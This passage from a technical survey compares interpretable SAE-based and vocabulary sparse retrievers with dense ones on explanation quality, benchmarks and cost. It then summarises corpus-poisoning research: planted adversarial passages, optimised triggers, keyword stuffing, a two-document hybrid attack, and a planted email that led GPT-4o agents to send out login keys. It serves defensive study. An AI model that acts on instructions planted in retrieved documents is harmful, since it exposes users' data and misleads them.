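Clavié, Lee and colleagues reviewed 500 of Gemini's assignments, chosen at random, and agreed with all of them. This is strong evidence that Gemini sorted the features as the researchers would have, although reviewers tend to accept answers that look plausible. It is not evidence that each feature's name is accurate. For instance, the published examples for "normal" include "normal, healthy person" and "normal physiology", but they do not show whether the feature would also respond to a normal distribution in statistics.

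Suppose an assistant retrieves a page for a question about installing a code library, and the software development feature contributes most to the page's ranking. The auditor learns the page's general subject and why it outranked pages about travel expenses. But a legitimate installation guide and a copy that recommends a malicious package would both activate this feature. The feature also doesn't explain why the page outranked other installation guides, unless it was more active on that page.

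Broad labels are more informative when they seem out of place. If the software development feature is strongly active on a page filed under holiday policy, the auditor has a reason to open it, even if the feature added nothing to the page's rank.

### A Tamil question and an English passage

Formal and colleagues publish SPLARE's explanations beside those of the Llama-based SPLADE. For the Tamil question about deaths under British rule, the relevant passage is in English and describes the British Indian Army's campaigns in the Second World War. SPLARE ranked it 4th and SPLADE 23rd.

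The table lists the ten largest contributions for each model as shares of the passage's score, with SPLARE's descriptions shortened. Entries in the same row are unrelated.

| SPLARE feature | Share (%) | SPLADE token | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical or cultural contexts | 10.5 | Indian | 12.6 |
| India | 8.7 | Indians | 11.2 |
| Traditional experiences versus local accommodation | 7.5 | casualties | 9.0 |
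| Colonial powers, mainly Britain and France | 6.6 | India | 8.5 |
| Military casualties | 6.5 | indian | 7.6 |
| Statistics on war casualties | 5.9 | British | 7.5 |
| India's economy and connectivity | 5.2 | deaths | 6.8 |
| Protests and civil rights | 5.0 | fatalities | 5.3 |
| Historical events and political movements | 4.9 | india | 4.7 |
| Corporate structure and business | 4.4 | Raj | 4.5 |

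SPLADE's ten tokens express three ideas. Five forms of "Indian", including "indian", contribute 44.6% of the score, words for death contribute 21.1%, and "British" and "Raj" contribute 12.0%. An auditor who reads English can merge the duplicates and understand the match in a few seconds. Formal and colleagues criticise this redundancy and the model's reliance on English word pieces for a Tamil question, and both may well hurt its retrieval.

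SPLARE ranked the passage higher, but its explanation is harder to read. The features for India, colonial powers and casualties fit the question well and together contribute 27.7%. The feature that contributes the most has a label so vague that it could apply to much of an encyclopedia. The features for accommodation and corporate structure, which contribute 11.9%, fit neither the question nor the quoted part of the passage.

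Another Tamil question, about the temperatures a human can withstand, shows how a readable list can help diagnose a failure. SPLADE ranked the relevant passage 73rd. Seven tokens account for the passage's entire score, and "human", "Human" and "humans" supply 71% of it. None of the seven refers to temperature, although the passage is about how people adapt to heat and cold. SPLARE's matching features include ones for temperature and fever, and it ranked the passage 2nd.

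A puzzling label may still be correct. One of SPLARE's top features for a passage on hormone receptors concerns acne medication. The passage mentions retinoic acid, and doctors treat acne with drugs from the same family. An auditor without medical knowledge could easily dismiss this sensible match.

### Strong examples and weaker uses

SPLARE's published failures include a search for a code change that adds "pools". The relevant document is Python code that creates thread pools, which let a program run several tasks at once. A feature described as the comforts and amenities of a vacation supplies 28% of the document's score. Most likely, the feature responds to "pool" and its strongest examples came from descriptions of hotels. A language model describing the feature from those examples alone would be unlikely to mention software.

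Park and colleagues' descriptions carry the same risk, since each is based on only 30 passages. For a feature active in 20,000 passages, that sample is 0.15% of the total, so an auditor will almost always be looking at a passage that wasn't used to produce the description. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) quotes Anthropic researchers' concession that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations". A feature that seems to have one meaning may therefore have others in passages where it is only weakly active.

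An obvious remedy is to sample weaker examples as well. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model writes each description from up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. A different language model then uses the description to predict which new texts activate the feature. To make the test harder, some of the texts that don't activate the feature are chosen because they activate another feature with a similar direction. A label such as "vacation amenities" would be much more likely to fail this test than a test that used only top examples and random alternatives.

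Descriptions can also be too broad. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, imagine a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the available texts, a language model will probably describe the feature as responding to "Tom", and the usual test will give that description a perfect score. In an informal check, they had language models turn descriptions into search patterns and compared the matches with the features' activations. About half of the descriptions were nearly perfect. The others tended to match text where the feature was inactive.

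A related problem is feature absorption, in which a feature appears to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions where another feature activates instead. *DECODE* (2026) points out that checking features one at a time misses this problem, since each feature looks coherent alone. For example, a "password reset" feature might not activate on pages about one product because a feature for that product activates instead. An auditor who used the "password reset" feature to search for planted password pages would miss the ones about that product.

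### How far to trust an automated score

Since nobody can check every description by hand, researchers use language models to score them. Cai and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a description and equal numbers of texts that did and did not activate the feature, then measured how often it sorted the texts correctly. Guessing would score 50%. Xetrieval's descriptions generally scored higher than those of an ordinary SAE, whose labels for the Marx passage included "Detailed explanations of concepts". They also scored higher than those of an untrained SAE.

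The untrained SAE is an important control because a high score means little unless meaningless features would score lower. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) cites earlier studies in which random baselines scored about as well as trained SAEs on tests of this kind.

A good description of a feature doesn't show that the feature influences the ranking. Cai and colleagues tested for influence separately by removing the directions of shared features from the original document vectors. Similarity to the query fell on all seven of their datasets, and the average drop was larger than when they removed the same number of features from the ordinary SAE.

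High scores can mislead in another way. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports eight features whose descriptions scored above 0.9 on an automated test. When a language model wrote new texts to match those descriptions, none of the texts activated the features. For three of the eight, this may have been because the key words came right at the start of the text. The study also found features that seemed interpretable despite scoring 0.6 or below, so a strict cutoff would discard some useful ones.

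Dugan and colleagues tried a more demanding test on programs that distinguish AI-written from human-written text. They asked a language model to rewrite a document to remove only what a feature's description mentioned, then compared the change in the program's output with the feature's calculated importance. The correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 on academic peer reviews, but only 0.36 to 0.62 on more varied texts. It rose when the program used only features whose descriptions had scored well. A similar test would suit an SAE-based retriever, whose feature descriptions should predict how edits to a page change the page's score.

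### When several features share a name

A description can be true of a feature without identifying it. Park and colleagues' explanation of a failed search contained two features with identical descriptions, and McCann found that this is common even when experts write the labels. A public set of 722 features from two language models had only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. On average, knowing a feature's label left as much uncertainty about which feature it was as choosing among seven equally likely features.

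Those figures may overstate the problem for a retriever. The most common labels mostly concern grammar. The features also come from many layers of the two models, whereas a retriever's SAE normally takes its input from a single layer. On the other hand, 722 features is a small set compared with the roughly 131,000 in SPLARE, whose labels come mostly from language models.

McCann proposes a test for shared names. For a feature f and a similar feature g, the test gives a language model one text that activates only f and another that activates only g, and the model estimates how well each text fits f's description. The score is the fraction of text pairs in which the text for f gets the higher estimate. A description that fits both features equally well will score about 0.5, however accurate it is. An auditor could use this test to check whether two features with the same name respond to different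 things.

### From understanding features to finding bad documents

The reading tests all use ordinary text and measure whether someone can understand or predict a feature, whereas an auditor has to decide whether a document is suspicious. In the passage recognition test, one of the ten choices was always correct, while a retrieval log may contain no planted document, or one among thousands. The students also had no reason to suspect that someone had written a passage to mislead them.

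Opitz and colleagues' survey of similarity explanations points to datasets of human similarity judgments and to experiments on what models respond to, such as negation. These resources can show whether a model or an explanation matches human similarity judgments, but not whether the explanation helps people make better decisions.

To test whether feature descriptions improve auditors' decisions, an experimenter could give two groups of auditors the same retrieval logs, some containing planted documents, and show the descriptions to only one group. The experimenter would then compare how many planted documents each group found, how many harmless ones it flagged and how long it took. A third group could see the features with shuffled descriptions. If it did as well as the group with the correct descriptions, the content of the descriptions would not be what helped.

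## Benchmark comparisons: the cost in retrieval quality and speed

A readable retriever is of little use if it misses the documents people need. Researchers have measured the loss in retrieval quality, mostly with three benchmarks, much more thoroughly than the benefit to auditors.

### What BEIR, MTEB and LIMIT test

BEIR's 15 English datasets are meant to test how well a retriever works on material unlike its training data. Papers usually report the average nDCG@10, but some average over only 13 of the datasets, which changes the result. For example, SPLADE-v3 averages 0.517 on 13 datasets and 0.502 on all 15.

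MTEB is a broader benchmark for models that turn text into vectors. Its retrieval tasks come in English and multilingual sets, with smaller sets for code, medicine, law and chemistry. Papers usually multiply these scores by 100, so one point equals 0.01 on the original scale.

LIMIT is a stress test for retrievers that compress each text into one vector. The task is simple, but each document contains many unrelated details that must all fit in that vector. A staff directory whose profiles each list dozens of hobbies poses a similar problem when a user asks who likes falconry. An inverted index has a list of the profiles that mention "falconry", whereas each hobby barely affects a vector that represents the whole profile.

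### Single vectors, word matching and extracted features

*Latent Terms* reports BEIR results for three dense retrievers, first with their own scoring and then with BM25 applied to SAE features extracted from them. Contriever and Nomic use one vector per text. GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector (or late-interaction) retriever, which keeps a vector for every token. For each query token it finds the most similar document token, and it adds up these similarities:

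score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ xᵢ(q) · xⱼ(d)

| System | Own scoring | BM25 on SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 on words | 0.419 | – |
| SPLADE-v3 | 0.502 | – |
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

Contriever improves by 14%. Clavié, Lee and colleagues suspect that its light training left useful information in the token vectors that its single vector doesn't use. GTE-ModernColBERT, which already scores with token vectors, loses 9%. The same method applied to a BERT model with no retrieval training averages only 0.245, so most of the useful structure comes from the retriever, not the SAE.

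Nomic's small gain depends on tuning. The researchers adjusted BM25's constants separately for each dataset, which an operator can do only with queries whose correct answers are known. On the 14 datasets for which they also report results with default settings, Nomic's features average 0.536 with tuning and 0.527 without, compared with 0.530 for Nomic's own scoring. An operator with no labelled queries should therefore expect the readable version to roughly match the original.

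A single dataset can also distort these averages. BM25 has a slightly higher average than Contriever only because of Touché, a collection of arguments on controversial questions, where BM25 scores 0.667 and Contriever 0.153. Without Touché, Contriever averages 0.434 and BM25 0.401.

On LIMIT the differences are far too large for such details to matter. These are the shares of relevant documents that each system finds in its top 20:

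| System | Own scoring | BM25 on SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 on words | 0.949 | – |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.857 | 0.832 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 0.665 | – |
| Contriever | 0.027 | 0.510 |

Contriever finds less than 3% of the relevant documents, compared with 95% for plain word matching. Extracting features from its token vectors raises this to 51% without changing the model. SPLADE-v3 does much worse than BM25 even though both work with words, perhaps because its sparsity penalty makes it drop some of a document's many details.

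### Vocabulary terms against SAE features

Formal and colleagues trained SPLARE and a SPLADE model on the same Llama backbone with the same data, so the main difference between them is whether the dimensions are SAE features or vocabulary tokens. These are their MTEB retrieval scores after multilingual training:

| Test set | SPLARE | SPLADE on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 62.3 | 61.7 |
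| English | 59.3 | 58.9 |
| Code | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| Medicine | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Law | 60.8 | 60.7 |
| Chemistry | 78.1 | 77.4 |

Most of the differences are under one point. SPLARE is behind on code, where its features tend to be too generic. For example, the search for "pools" activated a feature about vacations. Its clearest advantage is in cross-lingual search. On XTREME-UP, which searches English passages using queries in 20 languages that have little training data, it leads 58.6 to 56.2. When both models had trained only on English, the gap was much wider, about 42 to 30.5. The vocabulary model is slightly ahead on the German and French sets, though.

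SAE-SPLADE, the smaller system that trains its SAE for retrieval, had similar results. Zong and colleagues compared it with a SPLADE model that they trained on the same data. The overlap column gives the average number of entries active in both a query and a document.

| System | MRR@10, MS MARCO | nDCG@10, BEIR (13) | Overlap | Entries per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLADE, same training | 0.377 | 0.488 | 1.47 | 118 |
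| SAE-SPLADE, 4 features per token | 0.371 | 0.485 | 0.33 | 66 |
| SAE-SPLADE, 8 features per token | 0.376 | 0.492 | 0.67 | 109 |
| SAE-SPLADE, 16 features per token | 0.382 | 0.496 | 1.37 | 191 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 0.387 | 0.500 | 1.40 | 165 |

Overlap measures how much computation a search takes. With 8.8 million passages, a simple search engine processes about 13 million index entries per query at SPLADE's overlap of 1.47, and about 6 million at SAE-SPLADE's overlap of 0.67 with eight features per token. At that setting, SAE-SPLADE therefore seems to do the same job as SPLADE with less than half the computation.

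The faster search comes from limiting the number of terms, not from the SAE. When Zong and colleagues gave ordinary SPLADE the same limit of eight entries per token, its overlap also fell to 0.67, its documents shrank to 90 terms, and its MRR@10 was 0.375. An operator can therefore get the faster search and keep ordinary words as labels.

Retrieval quality gives operators little reason to prefer SAE features to vocabulary terms for an English collection. If the collection is multilingual, they may have to choose between labels that are easier to read and a system that finds more documents.

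### The gap to the best dense models

SPLARE scored 62.3 on multilingual MTEB retrieval, which put it among the top ten models in March 2026. The leader in the published comparison, Qwen-3-Embedding-8B, scored 70.9. This 8.6-point gap doesn't measure the effect of sparsity alone, because the two systems also differ in their training and start from different language models. Formal and colleagues trained SPLARE on about 1.3 million queries from public datasets. They used no synthetic data and no preliminary round of retrieval training, both of which have become common among the top models, including Qwen's. Dense models in the same comparison range from 55.8 to 70.9, so training choices alone can evidently shift a score by more than 8.6 points.

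Isolating the effect of sparsity requires training dense and sparse models in the same way. *LACONIC* (2026) reports such an experiment with billion-parameter models. After preliminary training, the dense model scored 48.8 on MTEB retrieval and the sparse model scored 42.6. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap, raising the scores to 56.8 and 56.0. The paper suggests that the dense model led early because it can use all of its dimensions, while the sparse model is limited to a small number of non-negative weights.

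Other experiments favour sparse models. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) compared dense and sparse retrievers from the Lion family, which were trained in matching ways. A sparse model with a billion parameters had higher recall than a dense one with eight billion, and its nDCG was only 0.01 lower. The sparse models scored higher on most tasks, and nearly doubled the dense models' nDCG@10 when users were trying to identify something they half remembered. The dense models were better at finding clinical trials and scientific papers, possibly because sparse models handle rare terminology poorly.

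The most recent comparison, from November 2026, comes from Formal and colleagues' work on SPARSEUP. It covers four kinds of retriever built on ModernBERT, each with fewer than 150 million parameters:

| Model | Representation | BEIR (13) | BEIR (15) | LIMIT, recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseOn | One dense vector | 57.9 | 56.2 | 2.1 |
| LateOn | One dense vector per token | 58.9 | 57.2 | 89.7 |
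| SlideOn | SAE features | 58.7 | 56.7 | 23.5 |
| SPARSEUP-v2 | Vocabulary terms | 59.2 | 57.2 | 48.5 |

SPARSEUP-v2 had some advantages in training. It learned from a teacher model, and its fine-tuning included two datasets that DenseOn's and LateOn's did not. A version with the same training stages and data as DenseOn scores 58.1 on the 13 BEIR datasets, while DenseOn scores 57.9. The two are effectively tied in this comparison, which is the fairest test of how much vocabulary-based sparsity lowers retrieval quality in English.

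These BEIR scores no longer measure how well the models handle unfamiliar material. *mDenseOn with the mLateOn*, which describes the training data, lists FiQA, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER, all part of BEIR, among the fine-tuning sets. SPARSEUP uses the same data. On a version of BEIR that excludes contaminated material, SPARSEUP-v2 scores 59.5 and DenseOn 57.9, so the overlap doesn't explain the sparse model's good result.

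More specialised tests show larger differences, in both directions. On BRIGHT-Pro, where finding the right document requires reasoning, SPARSEUP-v2 scores 49.4 and DenseOn scores 29.6. SPARSEUP-v2 also leads on financial questions (66.7 to 59.8) and long documents (61.9 to 41.7), but trails on chemistry (72.5 to 76.4). Part of its lead on long documents comes from training on the same benchmark's training set, but the first SPARSEUP, which was not trained on that data, still scored 57.9.

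Good results require training designed for sparse retrieval. The first version of SPARSEUP started from a model already trained at large scale as a multi-vector retriever and scored 56.4 on the 13 BEIR datasets. Repeating the large-scale training with sparse vectors raised the score to 58.1. This extra stage took about three and a half days on four H100 GPUs, 50 times as long as fine-tuning.

### Why reports of the loss from SAEs disagree

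An operator who already has a dense retriever may prefer to add an SAE to it. Published estimates of the resulting loss in retrieval accuracy vary. Kang and colleagues say that retrieval with their SAE is nearly as accurate as with the original vectors, whereas Park and colleagues' concept-level system, CL-SR, falls clearly short of SimLM, the dense model it comes from. The table shows MRR on MS MARCO for the two groups' SAEs with 128 active features, and the loss relative to each original model.

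| What ranks the documents | Kang and colleagues (BGE) | Park and colleagues (SimLM) |
|---|---|---|
| Original dense vectors | 0.361 | 0.411 |
| Reconstructed dense vectors | 0.346 (−4%) | 0.371 (−10%) |
| Features, plain dot product, SAE trained only to reconstruct | 0.276 (−23%) | 0.316 (−23%) |
| Features, with a correction for ranking | 0.331 (−8%) | 0.368 (−10%) |

The 4% loss described as "nearly lossless" applies to reconstructed vectors, whose score still includes the cross-feature terms. Ranking by the features alone gives similar results in the two studies, with a 23% loss in both when no correction is made. Kang and colleagues correct for this during training with a contrastive loss, and Park and colleagues correct for it afterwards with BM25-style weights. The contrastive loss probably also explains why Kang and colleagues' reconstructions lose 4% and Park and colleagues' lose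 10%, although the studies use different dense models.

Ranking on features can reduce retrieval quality more outside these conditions. On unfamiliar BEIR collections, the loss is 19% with Kang and colleagues' features, compared with 8% with the reconstructions. With MiniCPM, an embedding model that has three times as many dimensions, ranking on features loses 22% even on MS MARCO. An operator who reads only the result for reconstructed vectors could badly underestimate the loss from switching to an index with exact explanations.

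CL-SR also retains only part of the dense model's ability to match queries with passages that are worded differently. Park and colleagues selected the 988 MS MARCO queries for which BM25 failed to return the right passage in its top 1,000. SimLM has an MRR@10 of 0.185 on these queries, compared with 0.143 for CL-SR and 0.106 for an early SPLADE model. CL-SR scores higher than the other sparse systems but 23% lower than SimLM, a gap more than twice as large as the one on all queries.

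*Latent Terms* avoids such losses with single-vector models because its SAE takes token vectors as input. An SAE that takes only a text's final vector can't recover details that the retriever left out of that vector.

### The price of a short explanation

Auditors would like short explanations, but each feature removed from the index takes some information with it. Formal and colleagues tested SPLARE with progressively tighter limits:

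| Features per query / document | Multilingual MTEB | English MTEB | XTREME-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 63.8 | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| 40 / 400 | 62.3 | 59.3 | 58.6 |
| 20 / 200 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 53.8 |
| 10 / 100 | 56.0 | 50.1 | 46.5 |

Reducing the number of features from 40 and 400 to 10 and 100 lowers the multilingual test score by 6.3 points, ten times SPLARE's advantage over its vocabulary-based counterpart. The drop is largest for cross-lingual search, at 12.1 points. However, an auditor then has to read at most ten contributions, which account for the whole score.

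It is probably better to rank with all 40 query features, so that retrieval would not suffer, and to show the auditor the ten largest contributions first, with their share of the score and the option to open the rest.

Training can reduce the cost of short lists. SPARSEUP-v2 uses a method named after Matryoshka dolls, which applies the training loss to several shortened versions of the same vectors:

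L = Σᵢ αᵢ · loss(top(q, aᵢ), top(d, bᵢ))

Here top(q, aᵢ) keeps the aᵢ largest entries of the query vector and top(d, bᵢ) keeps the bᵢ largest entries of the document vector. The shortest version has 16 query entries and 64 document entries, and the longest is the full vector. The weights αᵢ place 80% of the emphasis on the full vector. This training raises the BEIR average by 1.5 points when documents are cut to 64 entries and lowers it by at most 0.4 points when nothing is cut.

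Deleting the features that are active almost everywhere, which are often the vaguest, also shortens explanations. When Clavié, Lee and colleagues removed the most common 1% of features, nDCG@10 on MS MARCO fell by 1%. Removing the most common 10% lowered it by 8.3%, so this works only for the few most common features.

### Index size and search time

Sparse indexes are usually much smaller than dense ones. Park and colleagues compared several on the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages, running one query at a time:

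| System | Index size | Search on a CPU | Search on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLM | 26.0 GB | 924 ms | 5.6 ms |
| SPLADE | 2.6 GB | 164 ms | – |
| CL-SR, more accurate | 1.27 GB | 154 ms | – |
| CL-SR, efficient | 0.57 GB | 118 ms | – |

The dense index is about the expected size for 8.8 million uncompressed vectors. Operators often compress the vectors or use approximate search, which would narrow the gap, but Formal and colleagues point out in the SPLARE paper that standard benchmarks rarely include the resulting loss of accuracy. Dense search on a GPU is faster than any of the sparse searches on a CPU, so part of the saving from a sparse index is in hardware costs.

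Search times also depend heavily on software. Zong and colleagues report less than 10 ms per query for SAE-SPLADE on the same collection, and Formal and colleagues report about 5 ms for SPLARE, both with specialised sparse search engines. Multi-vector retrieval takes more space and time. ColBERTv2, a well-known example, needs 20 GiB and 58 ms, compared with 3 GiB for SAE-SPLADE.

These search times don't include encoding the query. In Park and colleagues' test, encoding takes 3.4 ms for SimLM and 3.9 ms for CL-SR, so the SAE adds only about half a millisecond. SPLARE runs a seven-billion-parameter model on every query, which could easily take longer than the search. A two-billion-parameter version scores 59.1 on multilingual MTEB, 3.2 points below the larger one. *Aligning LLMs with Sparse Retrieval via Adaptive Sparse Supervision* (2026) notes that sparse retrievers built on large models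 often activate a great many terms. This can remove their storage advantage.

### Re-encoding a collection

Changing the retriever usually means processing every document again. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. For 8.8 million passages of 100 tokens, a model of SPARSEUP's size would need about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 22 minutes on a GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations per second. SPLARE would need about 17 hours on the same GPU. For a billion passages, SPLARE would need roughly 80 days on one GPU, or one day on 80 GPUs.

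CL-SR avoids most of this work. Its SAE uses the vectors the dense retriever already stored, so an operator who kept them uncompressed doesn't have to run the language model on the documents again. *Latent Terms* doesn't change the retriever either, but it needs a vector for every token. A single-vector index doesn't store those, so the operator would have to encode the whole collection again.

Training the SAE itself takes fairly little compute. Park and colleagues needed about six hours on a consumer GPU, and Clavié, Lee and colleagues needed less than two hours on a data-centre GPU. SAE-SPLADE's SAE took about 35 hours to train, and retrieval training took another 24.

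## Attack experiments: how sparse, dense and hybrid retrievers hold up

Researchers have attacked dense retrievers many times, but word-matching and hybrid retrievers only occasionally. No published study appears to have tested poisoning against a SPLADE-type retriever. Judging whether a readable retriever is also harder to manipulate therefore depends partly on reasoning from how it scores documents.

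### Broad attacks on dense retrievers

Early attacks tried to plant a few passages that would be retrieved for many questions, including ones the attacker had never seen. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) reported a success rate above 50% against retrievers such as DPR with up to 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the collection. The same passages worked in collections on other subjects, such as finance. GASLITE, a later attack on dense retrievers, was one of five attacks that *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) used to test a method for tracing harmful text in retrieved documents.

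Most newer dense retrievers resist this kind of attack much better. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, gave the attacker full access to each model and planted 50 documents in collections of millions. They then counted how often at least one planted document reached the top 20 for questions that the attacker had not seen:

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
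|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Contriever and BGE-M3 are older and smaller, and the other four use large language models. Two more models, built for questions that require reasoning, fall between 8% and 24%.

Li and colleagues link Contriever's weakness to its use of a plain dot product, which lets a planted document score higher just by having a longer vector. Cosine similarity removes this advantage. They could not identify what protects GTE, whose developers have not published its training details. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models seem to resist the attack better. On HotpotQA, it succeeded for 25.1% of questions with the smallest model and 11.0% with the largest.

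The attacker's full access to the model also mattered. When Li and colleagues took documents tuned to one retriever and planted them in another's collection, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time for every pair of models.

### One document for one question

An attacker who knows what users will ask has a much easier task. Chang and colleagues chose 100 questions from each of 11 BEIR collections and planted one document for each question, with a payload instructing the language model to answer "Yes". They only needed to be able to request vectors from the embedding model, without access to the retriever's internals.

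The payload alone never reached the top five in any collection. With an optimised trigger of ten tokens or fewer added, the document reached the top five almost every time in seven of the collections. MS MARCO and ArguAna were harder, but longer triggers typically raised the rate there above 80%. These results come from one default embedding model. Chang and colleagues repeated the attack on eight models, including commercial ones, using FiQA, a collection of financial questions, and it almost always succeeded on each one.

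One of the eight was the largest Qwen3 model, which let through at most 11% of the broad attacks in the previous table. Its resistance to documents that must work for many unknown questions evidently doesn't extend to a document written for one known question. The 0% for GTE also doesn't carry over to the default model in Chang and colleagues' study, which is a much smaller retriever with the same family name.

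Collection size made no visible difference. FEVER, with 5.4 million documents, was as easy to attack as collections with a few thousand. Success seemed to depend on how many good answers the planted document had to beat. Chang and colleagues measured this as the query's similarity to the fifth-best clean document, the one a planted document has to displace. In MS MARCO, this similarity averaged 0.82 for failed attacks and 0.75 for successful ones. A company's collection may hold only one or two pages on a narrow topic, which would leave questions on that topic poorly protected.

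Most of the 11 language models that Chang and colleagues tested gave the attacker's answer nearly every time once the planted document was in the prompt. In a multi-agent system built on GPT-4o, one planted email led the agents to send out private login keys in 80% of trials. Rephrasing the user's question before the search lowered retrieval of the planted document by less than ten percentage points in most collections, and did not lower it when attackers had prepared for several phrasings.

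Triggers also carried over between models more often than the broad attacks did. Those built on one commercial model averaged 74% retrieval across the models tested, but a trigger from a small open model reached only 10% on that commercial model. Keeping the embedding model secret therefore gives some protection, but not enough to rely on. Chang and colleagues did not test rerankers or hybrid retrieval, and acknowledge that either might weaken the attack.

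### Attacks through the query

Some attacks, such as DeRAG, alter the user's query and leave the document collection unchanged. The attacker needs a way to modify the query, and an auditor who inspects only the documents will miss the attack.

Li and colleagues also tested changes to queries, although these imitate ordinary users, not attackers. On MS MARCO, a single misspelt word lowered Contriever's nDCG@10 by about 42%, compared with 6% to 12% for the general-purpose models built on large language models. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered every model's score by 22% to 27%. The ranking of models also changes. GTE is among the most stable on both tests, but some models that resist planted documents handle misspellings badly, so resistance to planted documents and resistance to query changes need to be tested separately.

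### Why word matching resists tuned text

In a dense retriever, every word of a text can affect every number in its vector. An attacker can therefore search for a string, possibly a meaningless one, that moves a planted text's vector close to the query's. This kind of search doesn't work against BM25, because a query word missing from the planted text adds nothing to its score, however close the two dense vectors are.

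BM25 scores a passage only on the words it shares with the query, so adding other words does not raise its BM25 score, even if they raise a neural model's score. In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) added words from a reranker's prompt to passages. One reranker, monoT5, moved the altered passages up by as many as 64 places on average. BM25 was not affected, because the added words did not come from the queries.

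Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, report another result in BM25's favour. They had a language model rewrite relevant passages to include invented facts, contradictions or faulty reasoning, and mixed the rewrites into a question-answering collection. With BM25, the attack success rate was zero when the rewrites made up 5% to 20% of the data, and 1.1% when they made up 30%. A dense retriever trained to resist such passages still had an attack success rate of 7.2% when they made up 10% of the data.

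BM25 still cannot detect false statements, such as the altered date in the Magic Flute example. Kumar and colleagues conclude that their false passages exploited properties of dense vectors, and note that deliberately optimised documents would probably do more damage. Their attackers also did not try to score highly on word matching.

### Keyword stuffing

An attacker who can guess the question can easily write a document that scores well on word matching. With k at 1.2 and a passage of average length, BM25's term-frequency factor is 0.45 for one occurrence of a query word, 0.81 for five, and never more than 1. A single occurrence therefore gives almost half the maximum score for that word, and a planted document that includes the whole question gets this score for every word in it.

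Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured the effect on 623 queries from SciFact and NFCorpus, a medical collection. For each query they planted five documents that contained the query and a payload. The table gives the share of queries for which at least one of the five reached the top ten:

| Retriever | SciFact | NFCorpus |
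|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100% | 87.6% |
| LSA | 100% | 82.4% |
| Hybrid of BM25 and LSA | 100% | 91.0% |
| BGE-small | 100% | 98.8% |

LSA (latent semantic analysis) is an older technique for condensing word counts into a short dense vector, here of 64 numbers. BGE-small is a modern dense retriever. The hybrid using LSA gave no protection: a single planted document reached its top ten for 100% of the SciFact queries and 88.9% of the NFCorpus queries. But because LSA relies on word counts, this result is weak evidence about hybrids with a neural retriever.

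Attackers don't need to know the exact question. On 162 longer SciFact queries, documents containing two randomly chosen query words reached the hybrid retriever's top ten 39.5% of the time, and documents containing four did so 89.5% of the time. Four words were about 40% of the significant words in these queries.

As in the password example, the payload had almost no effect on the ranking. It left BM25's nDCG@10 unchanged on SciFact and almost unchanged on NFCorpus.

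Sung and colleagues tested a filter that rejects documents containing at least 95% of a query's words. It removed every document that repeated the full query. But good documents can also match this closely, especially when the query is short. On NFCorpus, where queries average 2.5 significant words, the filter cut the hybrid's nDCG@10 on the clean collection from 0.267 to 0.134.

Dense retrievers are vulnerable to stuffing too, as the BGE-small results show. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) inserted queries into random web passages and checked where five dense retrievers ranked them among 8.8 million others. With the heaviest stuffing they tried, the altered passages reached the top five in 34% to 47% of cases. They also added an unrelated sentence to relevant passages, which still ranked in the top five 33% to 66% of the time, so an attacker can hide a payload in a relevant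 document without lowering its rank much. Larger or more accurate models were not reliably safer.

A retriever trained to resist one kind of attack may remain vulnerable to another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that training against optimised strings does not reliably protect a model from inserted content.

### Hybrid retrieval and the planted pair

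BM25 ignores strings tuned to a dense model, and a dense retriever may be less impressed by repeated keywords. It seems to follow that an attacker would struggle to fool a mixture of the two. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested this with an unusual attack that plants two documents. One reads like ordinary technical guidance and is meant to connect harmless topics to the attack. The other contains the payload. Thornton used three measures:

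- Joint retrieval: both documents appear among the top results for the target query.
- Stealth: fewer than 30% of a set of harmless queries retrieve the documents.
- Overall success: joint retrieval and stealth together.

The hybrid score was

score(q, d) = α · v(q, d) + (1 − α) · b(q, d)

where v is the dense similarity and b is the BM25 score, each rescaled for every query to run from 0 to 1. Suppose α is 0.7. A planted document with v = 1 and b = 0.1 scores 0.73, and an honest page with 0.9 on both scores 0.90. The dense retriever alone would have put the planted document first.

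The main experiment used 67,941 questions and answers from Security Stack Exchange, a forum for security professionals, and 50 attacks tuned to the dense model. Thornton then ran 25 attacks aimed at both scores, on a 2,000-document sample of the forum, and another 25 attacks on a 2,000-document sample of Wikipedia articles from FEVER. The table shows the results for the top five:

| Attack | Ranking | Joint retrieval | Stealth | Overall success |
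|---|---|---|---|---|
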